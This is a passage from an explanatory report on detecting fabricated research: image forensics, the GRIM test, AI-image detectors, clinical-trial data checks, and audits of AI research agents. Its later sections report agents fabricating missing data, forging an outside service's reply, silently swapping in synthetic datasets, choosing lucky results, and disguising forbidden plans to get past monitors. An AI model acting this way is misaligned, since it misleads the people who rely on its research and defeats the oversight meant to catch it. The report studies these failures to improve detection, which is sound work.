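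The study also describes what Imagetwin misses. The researchers found some problems only by eye. Scanning a whole PDF sometimes missed a duplication that scanning a single high-resolution figure caught, and vice versa. Results also changed over time because the company kept improving the software and adding images. The researchers therefore had to scan the articles repeatedly, since one that came back clean might be flagged months later.

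Software that looks for overlap between images cannot detect every kind of reuse. If an author photographs two separate areas of one tissue slide and presents them as two different animals, the photographs share no pixels, so the software will find no match, though a reader might suspect something from the similar staining. Imagetwin also could not find problems in graphs or line drawings during the ASM pilot, but Proofig says in *Image Duplication Detection* that its tool now compares charts and plots.

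### The GRIM test

A reader with a calculator can show that some invented numbers are impossible. The GRIM test (short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means") checks whether a reported average is possible given the reported number of people.

Suppose 20 people rate their pain from 1 to 7 in whole numbers, and a paper reports a mean of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, so their mean must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. A sum of 69 gives 3.45 and a sum of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 ratings can have a mean of 3.47.

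The test works best on small samples. With two decimal places, a mean can end in 100 different ways, from .00 to .99. If N people each give one whole-number answer and N is below 100, only N of those endings are possible. Someone who makes up the decimals at random will then land on an impossible one with probability

1 − N/100.

The test catches 80% of random means for groups of 20 people and 50% for groups of 50. With 100 or more people, every two-decimal ending is possible, so the test catches nothing. The same is true if 20 people each answer five questions and the paper reports the average of all the answers, because 100 answers allow steps of 0.01. But a fabricator who invents several means needs all of them to pass, and five random means for groups of 20 would do so only about 0.03% of the time.

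Like other discrepancies, an impossible mean is a reason to ask for the data but not proof of fraud. If one of the 20 people skipped the question and the other 19 ratings added up to 66, the mean would be 66/19, which rounds to 3.47. The paper's only error would then be not reporting the missing answer. A typing error or an unusual way of rounding could also produce an impossible mean.

The test also misses fabricators who invent the individual answers instead of the average. A short program can make up 20 plausible ratings and calculate their mean, and that mean will always pass. AI makes this easier for people who can't write such a program. An AI research agent might produce the same kind of result without intending to deceive anyone, for example by filling a missing dataset with placeholder values and analysing them correctly.

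### Why a newly generated image is different

Duplicate finders can only catch a fabricator who reuses material, and the GRIM test can only catch one who reports impossible numbers. A fabricator who makes a new image that fits the rest of the paper may do neither.

Paper mills reused images partly because making a convincing new blot took skill or an actual experiment. With an image generator, it takes neither. A database search can still catch a mill that puts one generated blot in 20 papers, but the mill could avoid this by generating 20 different blots with hardly any more effort.

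Altering a published image may be riskier for the fabricator than generating one from nothing, because the original could be in a duplicate finder's database. It is unclear how well these tools can match an original to a version that AI has redrawn. If only the bands look different, enough of the small spots in the background might survive for a match, or the generator might have redrawn them all.

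### Can people recognise generated images?

*Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data* (Hartung, Reuter and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of 816 students at German universities. Each saw eight real photographs of stained mouse kidney tissue and eight images that the researchers had made with Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator. Participants with no experience of histology, the study of tissue under a microscope, classified 54.5% of the images correctly, only slightly better than guessing. Those with experience classified 69.3% correctly.

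The experienced group recognised 69% of the generated images and mistook 31% of the real ones for generated ones. Ten of its 526 members got every image right, more than luck would explain, so some people may have a talent for this. But the generated images were fairly crude. The researchers had adapted the generator to kidney tissue with only 3 real images for one set and 15 for the other, and participants found the second set harder to recognise. The researchers also didn't select the most convincing images, whereas a forger could make hundreds and publish the best.

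The experienced group, labelled experts in the study, were mainly undergraduates, and a practising pathologist might do better. But the participants knew that some of the images were fake, while a reviewer gets no such warning and may not be an expert in the technique behind every figure in a paper.

A newer test used working researchers and a much better generator. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 52 published images, either western blots or photographs of tumours grown under the skin of animals, and asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 to make each one appear to show the opposite result. They gave instructions in ordinary language, such as to keep the background and reverse the trend in the protein. A usable forgery took about 5 to 10 attempts and no manual editing.

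The researchers then showed the 52 originals and 52 forgeries to 24 active peer reviewers, all with PhDs and more than five years' experience. On average, the reviewers were right 50.5% of the time. They called 38.5% of the forgeries and 38.5% of the real images fake, so the images they flagged were no more likely to be forged than the ones they didn't.

Differences in method may explain part of the fall from 69% to 50%, along with improvements in generators. Luo and colleagues altered real images instead of creating new ones, tested other kinds of picture, and kept only the attempts that had worked. Keeping only successful attempts makes the forgeries harder to spot than typical output, but a forger would do the same. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) cites a blind survey that also found poor detection. The survey asked 250 scientists to tell real microscope images from generated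 ones, and the experts were right 40% to 51% of the time.

### Three free detectors

Software might recognise generated images even if people can't. An AI-image detector is usually a model trained on many real and generated pictures, and it estimates how likely each new picture is to be generated. In principle it can pick up faint regularities in the pixels that no person would notice.

In *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, Gosselin (2025) tested three free detectors that an editor might find with a quick web search. Gosselin ran them on 48 blots made with ChatGPT in May 2024 and 48 real blots from four biology journals in 2015, before image generators were widespread. Gosselin cropped every image to four lanes, then repeated the test on only the middle two. An image counted as flagged if a detector gave it a probability above 50% of being AI-generated.

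The table gives specificity, the share of real images that a detector correctly identifies as real (100% minus the false-positive rate).

| Detector | Sensitivity, four lanes | Specificity, four lanes | Sensitivity, two lanes | Specificity, two lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 95.8% | 54.2% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| Hive Moderation | 18.8% | 87.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% |
| Illuminarty | 70.8% | 41.7% | 20.8% | 83.3% |

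Of the three detectors, only Is It AI? was clearly better than guessing. Illuminarty flagged 34 of the 48 generated blots, but also 28 of the 48 real ones. The detectors often gave opposite results for the same image, so an editor who used all three would frequently have to decide which result to trust.

Cropping is just as troubling. Is It AI? missed 2 of the generated blots when they showed four lanes, but 20 when they were cropped to two. A forger could avoid many flags by cropping an image. Blots contain little detail to begin with, and published ones are often tightly cropped and low in resolution.

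The samples were small, so the percentages are uncertain. With 48 real images, the true specificity of Is It AI? on four-lane blots could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 68%. Gosselin also tested images from only one generator and used only free tools, so paid or specialised detectors might do better.

### What a flag means when few images are generated

Half of Gosselin's images were fake. A journal would presumably see a much smaller share, and this changes what a flag is worth. Let b be the base rate (here, the share of images that are generated), s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

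sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

Nobody knows the real base rate, but suppose it is 1%. Of 10,000 blots, 100 are then generated and 9,900 are real. With a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.54, like those of Is It AI? on four-lane blots, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| Real | 4,554 | 5,346 | 9,900 |
| All blots | 4,650 | 5,350 | 10,000 |

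Only 96 of the 4,650 flags are right. A flag from the best of the three detectors therefore raises the probability that a blot was generated from the 1% an editor would have assumed before the scan to about 2%, which is no basis for accusing anyone. The journal would also have to investigate almost half of the blots it received.

The false-positive rate matters more here than the sensitivity. Even if the detector caught every fake, only about 2% of its flags would be correct, because it wrongly flags 46% of real images in this example. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1% of real images. Cropping images to two lanes lowers the false-positive rate of Is It AI? to 8.3%, but then only about 7% of flags are correct and the detector misses more than 40% of the fakes.

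Gosselin suggests using detectors only on papers that already look suspicious, for instance because the authors have several retractions. If 30% of the blots in such papers were generated, 47% of the flagged blots would be generated ones. That could help an editor decide which original files to ask for first, but the editor would still need other evidence before rejecting the paper. This approach would not help with an author who has a clean record.

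### Newer generators and specialised detectors

Generators have improved since Gosselin made those blots in 2024. Luo and colleagues tested three commercial detectors on their 2026 forgeries, including two that Gosselin had also tested. Both studies report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real image. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

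| Detector | AUC in Gosselin (images from 2024) | AUC in Luo and colleagues (images from 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | not tested | 0.79 |
| Is It AI? | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Illuminarty | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The drop for Is It AI? could mean that generators are improving faster than detectors, but the two sets of images also differed in other ways. Luo and colleagues altered real pictures and included tumours as well as blots. The company may also have changed its detector in the meantime. Two of the three detectors still did better than the human reviewers, so software can pick up something that people don't see. But Luo and colleagues found no threshold at which any of the three would be dependable enough for routine use.

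Work on ordinary pictures also suggests that detectors become outdated quickly. *Unmasking deepfakes with AI*, from the Quebec AI research institute Mila, reports that detectors trained on older datasets could barely recognise images from modern generators, while a detector trained on newer images did very well. So a journal can't buy a detector once and rely on it, and any published accuracy score applies to a particular generator at a particular time.

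All of these detectors were built for general pictures, but real blots have smooth backgrounds and blurred edges that might look artificial in a photograph of a street. Researchers have therefore built detectors specifically for blots. *Robust Source Attribution of Synthetically Generated Western Blot Images* (Hyatt, Thiruvathukal and Moreira, 2024) examines how brightness varies across an image at coarse and fine scales, where generators can leave characteristic patterns. In preliminary results, its method outperformed earlier ones, including on compressed images, and could also identify which type of generator had made a blot.

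But a journal doesn't know which generator a forger used. In *GAN-Blot*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested existing detectors on blots from a new generator that the detectors had not been trained on. They first tried six published detectors designed mainly for ordinary pictures or faces. The table shows the detectors' results on a random sample of 1,640 generated blots and on 1,654 blots from older papers, which the researchers treated as free of AI.

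| Detector | Generated blots flagged | Older published blots wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RINE | 30.8% | 10.7% |
| UnivFD | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Effort | 18.0% | 28.5% |
| FatFormer | 1.0% | 0% |
| LNCLIP-DF | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| NPR | 0.1% | 0% |

Effort flagged real blots more often than generated ones. The last three detectors called nearly everything real, so they almost never raised a false alarm. RINE did best, but its sensitivity fell to 11.4% on a separate set of 360 generated blots that the researchers had checked for plausibility. That set is closer to what an editor would face, since a forger would also discard unconvincing images.

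Detectors made for blots did little better. One, by Manjunath and colleagues, separated real from fake in its own test set but gave the new generator's blots scores much like those of real ones. Shao and colleagues also tested all 120 configurations of a detector by Cardenuto and colleagues. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes and the share of real images that a detector gets right. The median was 49.5%, about the same as guessing. Only four configurations exceeded 60%, and an editor would have no way to identify them in advance.

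Shao and colleagues also sent a small set of generated blots to the paid services of Imagetwin and Proofig, and neither flagged any as AI-generated. The researchers describe this as a limited check, and it did not test how well the two products find duplicates. Proofig advertises that it can detect synthetic blots, microscope images and medical scans, so a larger independent test would be valuable.

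Developers can retrain detectors on the new blots, and Shao and colleagues plan to release about 46,000 of them for this purpose. *SciFigDetect* (2026) offers a similar test set for other kinds of scientific figure. Retraining should help against known generators, but the next one may again produce images that the detectors have not learned to recognise. Forgers who can use the same detectors can also keep generating images until one passes.

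### The case for proof of origin

Even a good detector would be less reliable on the files journals publish. Elisabeth Bik told Times Higher Education that proving an image is AI-generated is "really hard", especially after publication. By then, heavy compression has removed much of the fine detail the camera recorded, and with it many of the traces a detector could use. She uses Imagetwin and Proofig to search for reused images, but finds that they often miss generated ones and sometimes flag low-contrast images from older papers, probably by mistake. Journals would do better to run these checks on the original, uncompressed files.

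Jinjin Gu, a computer scientist at the research institute INSAIT, raised a different objection in the same article. If AI has removed noise from a real photograph, increased its resolution or filled in one small area, there is no clear answer to whether the image is "AI-generated". Some of these changes are harmless, but a single added band could reverse a paper's conclusion. Gu also pointed out that detecting AI is not the same as detecting fraud, because a disclosed AI illustration may be legitimate and a conventionally edited photograph may be seriously misleading.

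Gu therefore recommends asking where an image came from, which puts the burden on the author. An honest author can meet it just by supplying files that the experiment produced anyway, while finding flaws in a forgery gets harder as generators improve.

Hartung and colleagues propose combining access to original data with a technical standard such as C2PA, which attaches a record of a file's history to the file. A camera or microscope that supports such a standard digitally signs each picture it takes, using a secret key stored in the device. Editing software can then add a signed entry for each change. If someone alters the picture without recording the change, the signature no longer matches, and a journal's software can detect this automatically. The check doesn't depend on how realistic the picture looks, so a better image generator would not defeat it.

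The makers of microscopes and blot imagers would first have to build signing into their equipment, and laboratories keep these machines for many years. Until they replace them, honest authors with old microscopes would have no signature to show. If only a few laboratories can provide one, a missing signature is almost no evidence of fraud, for the same reason that most flags are wrong when few images are AI-generated.

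Luo and colleagues suggest two steps that journals could take sooner: requiring original, uncropped images on submission, such as the full membrane of a blot, and checking the metadata, the information a camera stores in a file about when and how it took the picture. Journals would ask authors about missing metadata. These checks would catch careless forgers, but ordinary metadata is easy to edit, and honest authors often lose it when they export a figure from one program to another.

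They also advise reviewers to look for biological inconsistencies, such as a band at the wrong molecular weight or a tumour that grows implausibly fast. This makes better use of a biologist's knowledge than hunting for odd pixels. It is unclear whether it works, because the 24 reviewers in their study, who did no better than chance, had no special instructions. A test of the idea would need to include real images, since real experiments also produce strange bands.

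A signature used as proof of origin can show which machine recorded an image and on what day, but not what was in the sample. A researcher could run a blot with the wrong cells, photograph it with a camera that signs its images, and write a false caption. That takes more effort than prompting an image generator, and it requires a working laboratory, which many paper mills may not have.

A camera's signature can't help verify a graph, because a graph is drawn from numbers. An AI research agent can plot invented data accurately, and the file's history will correctly show that plotting software made it. To establish where the numbers came from, a checker would need a record that links each plotted value to the measurement or program run that produced it.

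## What do checkers catch when they see the raw data and work records?

Reviewers and forensic tools mostly work from the finished paper. Journals usually ask for original files only after seeing something odd in a figure, so what they find doesn't show what a checker would find in the files behind papers that look fine. One medical journal came close to trying this with clinical trials, and researchers have since run related tests on AI research agents.

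### Patient data at Anaesthesia

A trial report mostly gives averages for groups of patients. Reviewers rarely see the spreadsheet behind those averages, which has a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) describes checks of 526 randomised trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle, one of the journal's editors, had the spreadsheets for 153 of them.

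| | Trials | Carlisle found false data | Carlisle judged the trial fatally flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

"Fatally flawed" means he thought a journal would have retracted the trial if the problems had come to light after publication. "False data" is broader. It covers copied tables and repeated blocks of numbers, but also impossible values and wrong calculations, which can be honest mistakes. Anaesthesia published two of the trials after helping the authors fix errors that seemed unintentional.

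A spreadsheet gives a checker far more numbers to examine than a paper does. A typical paper reported ten numbers, the mean and spread of five measurements taken before treatment, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle coloured the cells by value so that repeats stood out, searched for the same run of numbers in different groups, examined final digits and recalculated the reported averages. Inventing data for 89 patients without leaving a pattern in any column is harder than inventing one plausible average.

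He also tried to find false data from the averages alone. Randomised groups should start out similar, but not too similar, so he calculated how likely the reported averages were to arise by chance. In 61 (84%) of the 73 trials with false data, this probability was not below the 1% threshold that the New England Journal of Medicine had used to trigger an investigation. A journal that requested spreadsheets only after an odd result on this test would have missed most of the trials with false data.

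### Did suspicion decide whose data he saw?

The gap between 44% and 2% could be misleading if Carlisle had asked for data mainly from trials that already looked wrong. He did so until March 2019, when he had requested spreadsheets for only 16 of 314 trials. The journal then began asking for them routinely from seven countries, including those that submitted the most trials. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) reports that the journal also asked for them for every trial it had provisionally accepted. After this change, Carlisle had spreadsheets for 137 of 212 trials.

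The share of spreadsheets with false data fell only from 8 of 16 (50%) to 59 of 137 (43%) once most requests became routine. If suspicion explained the result, the share should have dropped sharply.

Country could still explain part of the gap, because the trials without spreadsheets came from a different mix of places. Comparing each country with itself avoids this problem. These are the five countries that submitted the most trials, counting all their trials, with or without spreadsheets:

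| Country | False data found, before March 2019 | False data found, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| China | 4 of 47 (9%) | 23 of 49 (47%) |
| South Korea | 2 of 61 (3%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| India | 1 of 27 (4%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Japan | 0 of 19 (0%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Egypt | 5 of 25 (20%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| All five | 12 of 179 (7%) | 44 of 115 (38%) |

Most of the false data in the first period probably went unnoticed, since authors in all five countries are unlikely to have become so much less reliable within about a year. Carlisle found no false data in the 39 early Chinese trials whose spreadsheets he did not see. If they resembled the later ones, about 18 of the 39 contained false data.

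Part of the increase may come from how Carlisle judged the trials. He knew where each one came from, and he acknowledges that he may have looked harder at those from China and Egypt. The classifications are his opinion, and since nobody planted errors in the spreadsheets, his sensitivity and false-positive rate are unknown. A cleaner design would request data for every trial. For nine months from June 2023, *Anaesthesia* requested data for every trial it sent to reviewers, according to *Ask, and it shall be given you*, but that study examined whether authors supply the files.

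Bramley and colleagues searched 209 trials from the second period for other ways to recognise the 35 that Carlisle's checks had marked as fatally flawed. The journal had patient data for all 35, but for only 66% of the 209. The flawed trials tended to have fewer authors and all took place at a single centre, but the same was true of many sound trials, and the team found no reliable way to tell them apart. A standard checklist for bias in trials did not distinguish them either, as 34% of the fatally flawed trials received its worst rating, compared with 44% of those with milder problems. The checklist assesses the methods a trial reports, which can be good even when the data are fabricated.

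Carlisle sometimes missed problems even when he had the spreadsheets. He did not notice repeated sequences in one trial's data until the authors had revised the paper four times. They then explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. The journal published another trial in March 2019 and asked for its data the same month. Carlisle found copied blocks in the 536-row spreadsheet only after he sorted it by age, height and weight. He spent more than 24 hours on that file, several times what a reviewer usually spends on a whole paper. Three other trials by one team shared some patients, with details such as age or weight changed. He discovered this only when he looked at the three spreadsheets together.

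### When an AI agent cannot complete its task

How much an AI research agent's work records matter depends partly on how often agents report results they don't have. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) tested this in *SciIntegrity-Bench* with 33 research tasks, each designed so that the agent had to either admit a problem or misreport something. For example, a data file might be empty, or the agent might lack access to a required tool.

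They ran agents based on seven language models once on each of 33 tasks, 231 runs in all, and judged the results from both the final reports and the records of what the agents did. They found misconduct in 36 runs (15.6%) and unsound work without misconduct in another 43, so 34.2% of runs had problems. Misconduct varied widely between models. Claude 4.6 Sonnet committed it in one of the 33 tasks and Kimi 2.5 Pro in 12.

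Claude's one failure is a good example of what a reader would miss. The task was to analyse sensor readings from industrial machines, but the data file contained nine column headings and no readings. Claude's program still reported loading 2,400 rows. Claude then gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines that were not in the data, and recommended a maintenance schedule. An engineer reading the report might see nothing wrong, but anyone who opened the data file would see the problem in seconds.

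The instructions to the agents made this behaviour more likely. They forbade stopping because of missing data and told the agents to keep going until they had written a report. Yang and colleagues repeated the three missing-data tasks with and without this pressure, three times for each model:

| | With pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 63 | 63 |
| Agent made up data | 36 (57.1%) | 35 (55.6%) |
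| Agent made up data and did not disclose it | 13 (20.6%) | 2 (3.2%) |

Without the pressure, agents made up data about as often, but they nearly always disclosed it. A reader can discount a result that openly uses simulated data, so records matter most when agents don't disclose that they made up data.

Yang and colleagues write in their summary that all seven models made up data when it was missing, but their table of repeated runs shows that GPT-5.2 never did. Under pressure, the other six made up data in every run with the empty sensor file. One of the three tasks included a week of real measurements that could support a limited analysis, and no model made up data under pressure in that task.

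These rates are not a base rate for ordinary AI research, because most real tasks can be completed and nearly all of these were traps. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since. The researchers did the judging themselves and did not measure how often they agreed with one another. Still, the test shows that an agent can fabricate results without anyone asking it to deceive, just because it was told to deliver a report.

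### The same projects with and without their records

The most direct test of what records add comes from Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, a different team from the Luo and colleagues who tested forged blots. They studied two systems that can carry out a machine-learning project and write the paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They looked for four faults:

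- Unsuitable benchmarks: choosing easy test datasets that make a method look good.
- Data leakage: letting a model learn from the test data, which researchers should hold back to measure its final performance.
- Metric misuse: reporting only the measures of success that look favourable.
- Post-hoc selection: trying many versions and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test data.

The team invented a new task so that the systems could not rely on memorised answers. In it, a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

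Post-hoc selection was the clearest problem. For each system, the team took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them by their results on the training and validation data, which researchers may use to choose between methods. They then swapped the test scores so that the top-ranked experiment had the worst score and the lowest-ranked had the best. A sound selection process would not be affected by this change. The AI Scientist v2 chose the lowest-ranked experiment in 49% of 200 trials, compared with none before the swap. Agent Laboratory's share rose from 1% to 10%.

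To check whether either system trained on the test data, the team secretly gave wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test examples, so an honest method could not be expected to score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system had trained on the test data, but three runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 100%. In those runs, it had used a smaller sample or data it had made itself instead of the full dataset.

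One Agent Laboratory run would have been much harder to catch from its paper. The system replaced the supplied dataset with a synthetic one, and the reason recorded in its logs was faster training or prototyping. The finished paper did not mention the substitution and reported a test accuracy of 66%. That was below the 70% an honest method could reach on the real data, so readers with only the paper would have had no reason to suspect the switch. They could have found it if they had the logs or code.

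The team then measured how much the records help an auditor. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. They told a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, what to look for and had it judge every project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

| Fault | Sensitivity, paper alone | False-positive rate, paper alone | Sensitivity, with records | False-positive rate, with records |
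|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor was right 51.4% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is close to chance, and it flagged flawed projects only slightly more often than sound ones. When it also saw the records, it was right 74.0% of the time.

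That is a large gain, but the auditor would still be hard to use where faults are less common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects have a particular fault. With only the papers, the auditor would flag 47 of these and about 399 sound projects, so 11% of its flags would be right. With the records as well, it would flag 78 flawed projects and 270 sound ones, so 22% would be right. A person would still have to check 348 flags, and the auditor would miss the other 22 flawed projects.

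Part of the gain may also come from how the team built the test. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers added examples by hand. For data leakage, they changed the code to include the test data in the training data and edited the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, an auditor reading only the paper had nothing to find and was bound to score poorly, although this is a fair imitation of a real fault that an agent fails to report. The results for post-hoc selection are more convincing because both systems did it on their own. For that fault, access to the records doubled the auditor's sensitivity and left its false-positive rate almost unchanged.

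Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* that the two systems were early ones without modern coding agents. Newer systems may make different mistakes, and newer auditors may catch more of them. But Miyai's team built a system with a modern coding agent and still struggled to detect fabricated descriptions in the papers it wrote.

### Why a number can match its source and still be wrong

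An auditor that wrongly flags 30% of sound projects creates a lot of work. Ordinary software can do some checks with almost no false alarms, such as confirming that a number in a report matches its source file. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) compared this kind of check with an AI auditor.

Dong started with 74 short scientific programs that a language model had written and that gave correct answers. Each became a small research package containing the program, its inputs, a log of the run, a results file and a written report. Every number in the report had a reference to its source. Dong then made a faulty copy of each package. In 49 copies, the report, results file and log disagreed. In the other 25, Dong made a result 1,000 times too large or 5% off and wrote the same wrong value in all three places.

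Tracing flagged all 49 inconsistent packages, none of the 25 consistent ones and none of the 74 originals. To see why it missed the consistent ones, let f(x) be the value that the program really produces from inputs x. Let L, R and P be the values in the log, the results file and the report. Tracing checks whether

P = R = L.

If all three copies contain the same value v, the check passes even if v isn't the program's real output, f(x), because it never compares the two. Tracing can therefore catch a copying error or a number changed only in the report, but not a fabricator who changes every copy.

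Rerunning the program checks whether P = f(x) instead. This caught 70 of the 74 faulty packages. The other four involved values so close to zero that the software treated the right and wrong answers as equal. But rerunning doesn't check the inputs, so if someone had invented x, the program would still reproduce the false result.

The AI auditor came from a different company than the model that wrote the programs. It read each package four times and flagged 23 of the 25 consistent falsehoods, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case the report gave 1,000 for a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the auditor calculated that it should be 1. In two of the 23 cases, the auditor flagged the package because of an error in its own calculation.

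It also flagged 12 of the 74 originals. Dong read these flags and found that 8 were correct, because the packages contained real mistakes Dong had made while building them, such as a wrong unit label. The other 4 were false alarms. Any test that counts flags on supposedly sound work as errors, including Luo's, may therefore make an auditor look worse than it is.

The result for consistent falsehoods is promising but rests on little evidence. Dong worked alone, and with only 25 cases the auditor's true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 74% to 99%. The programs were also short enough for a model to trace without running them. An auditor could not do this with a week-long simulation, and would have to rerun it or trust the log.

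Dong's other tests were less encouraging. In one, the auditor looked for errors in short programs that had passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. It had the complete code but found only 10.7% of the faulty programs in one reading and 30.0% in eight readings combined, while flagging 16.0% of the correct ones. If each reading had been an independent chance to find each error, eight readings would have found about 60%. The model mostly missed the same errors each time, just as a second reviewer often misses what the first one did. The auditor may not be to blame for some misses, because the instructions for many of these programs left the right answer unclear.

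Another test used tables of scientific measurements, 140 of them sound and 140 with an added fault. This time Dong compared the auditor with simple rules based on each table's documentation, such as "a length can't be negative."

| Checker | Faulty tables flagged | Sound tables flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 92 of 140 (66%) | 0 of 140 |
| AI auditor | 65 of 140 (46%) | 4 of 140 (3%) |
| Either one | 112 of 140 (80%) | 4 of 140 (3%) |

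The AI auditor and the simple rules caught different faults. The auditor noticed, for example, that three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres can't have an average radius of 1.6. But it missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which the simple rules caught. Carlisle found the same kind of fault by colouring cells. This suggests using ordinary software to search long tables for repeats and an AI auditor to check whether the numbers make scientific sense. Neither the auditor nor the rules caught any of the 20 tables in which Dong had shuffled the outcomes among 30% of the rows. Every value in those tables was real, but many were in the wrong row.

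### Monitoring 1,601 research runs

In these tests, researchers had arranged for something to go wrong. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead describes how agents were monitored while doing real research. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of small language models. They could propose a method, run it, see its score and try again.

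Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method. The system then locked the paper so the agent could not change the description after seeing the result. One AI monitor checked the code for rule violations, such as using data from the tests that would score the method. A second compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. After each run, a third monitor read the full record, including the agent's written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious.

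This process confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), which Chen and colleagues excluded from their reported results. In most of these runs, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it had built training data that imitated the tests or had disguised a forbidden plan to get it approved.

The most common form of cheating is reporting the luckiest score from several attempts. Checkers can catch this only with a record of all the attempts, because neither the paper nor the code reveals it.

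The 2.4% is the share of runs in which the monitors found cheating, and the true share may be higher. The researchers did not plant known cases to see how many the monitors would miss. If the monitors caught 78% of cases, like Luo's auditor with full records, about 3% of runs involved cheating. If they caught 30%, like Dong's auditor after eight readings, about 8% did. The final reviewer was the same model as the agents, so it might share their blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder might manipulate the evaluation itself.

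### When the records are false too

All of these methods depend on the records being genuine, but an agent that fabricates a result can also fabricate the evidence for it. In one SciIntegrity-Bench task, an agent had to send text to an outside AI service for analysis but had no key to access it. The Qwen model wrote a fake reply from the service, with a message number and usage statistics, and based its report on it. Someone who checked the report against the saved reply would find that they match.

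Who keeps the record therefore matters. The service's own log would have shown that no request arrived, and an automatic system log would have shown that the agent created the reply itself. Files that an agent writes about its own work are weaker evidence, like a laboratory notebook that a researcher could fill in afterwards. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may fail against misuse that is deliberate or never appears in the logs.

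Some faults are also hard to judge even from a complete and honest record. In Luo's test, the auditor with full records had its highest false-positive rate, 42%, when checking for unsuitable benchmarks. A checker can see from a log which datasets an agent chose, but whether the choice was fair is a matter of scientific judgement, and experts may disagree.

Checkers may also be unable to tell from the records of a physical experiment whether its data are real. Carlisle caught fabricators who had copied blocks of spreadsheet cells or repeated sequences, but a program can generate plausible patient data without doing either. Neither the analysis logs nor a rerun would expose the fabrication. To find out whether the patients existed, a checker would need evidence from outside the agent's files, such as hospital records or the machines that took the measurements.

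## How well do AI reviewers find errors?

Logs and code helped AI auditors a great deal, but most AI reviewers get only the finished paper, as human reviewers do. Researchers test these AI reviewers in three ways. Some check whether a model finds mistakes that scientists later admitted in their own papers. Others plant errors and count how many the model finds. A few ask the model to judge the whole paper. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, since it may spot a wrong sign in an equation but be unable to tell whether the main result still holds.

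### Mistakes that authors later admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test built from 83 papers with 91 known errors. The errors came from authors' withdrawal notes and from PubPeer comments that the authors had accepted. All were serious enough to lead to a correction (59 errors) or a retraction (32). Each model received a paper's text and figures and had to describe and locate every error it found.

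OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the known errors. Only 6.1% of its flags, about one in 16, matched a known error. The researchers counted every other flag as false, so the 6.1% may be slightly too low if some papers contained errors that nobody had reported.

Detection rates depended heavily on the type of error. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs at least once, but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures.

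A year later, Google reported much higher detection rates on part of the same test. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a paper into sections by theme and spends more computing time on the harder ones. Separate AI agents check each section, then a final step merges their reports and searches the web to catch invented papers or theorems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model found 55.2% of the errors on its own, and the full tool found 89.7%.

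Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are not comparable with o3's 21.1%. They used only 26 of the papers, all in mathematics or computer science, with 29 errors in equations or proofs. This selection excluded the duplicated figures, which o3 never found, and kept the type of error it was best at finding. The grading was also more lenient. Son and colleagues required a model to identify both the right location and the right problem, while Google's grader accepted any logically equivalent description.

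o3's 62.6% in four attempts and Gemini's 55.2% in one are more comparable. Models have probably improved, but by much less than a jump from 21% to 90% suggests. Because the test included only 29 errors, the full tool's true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 74% to 96%.

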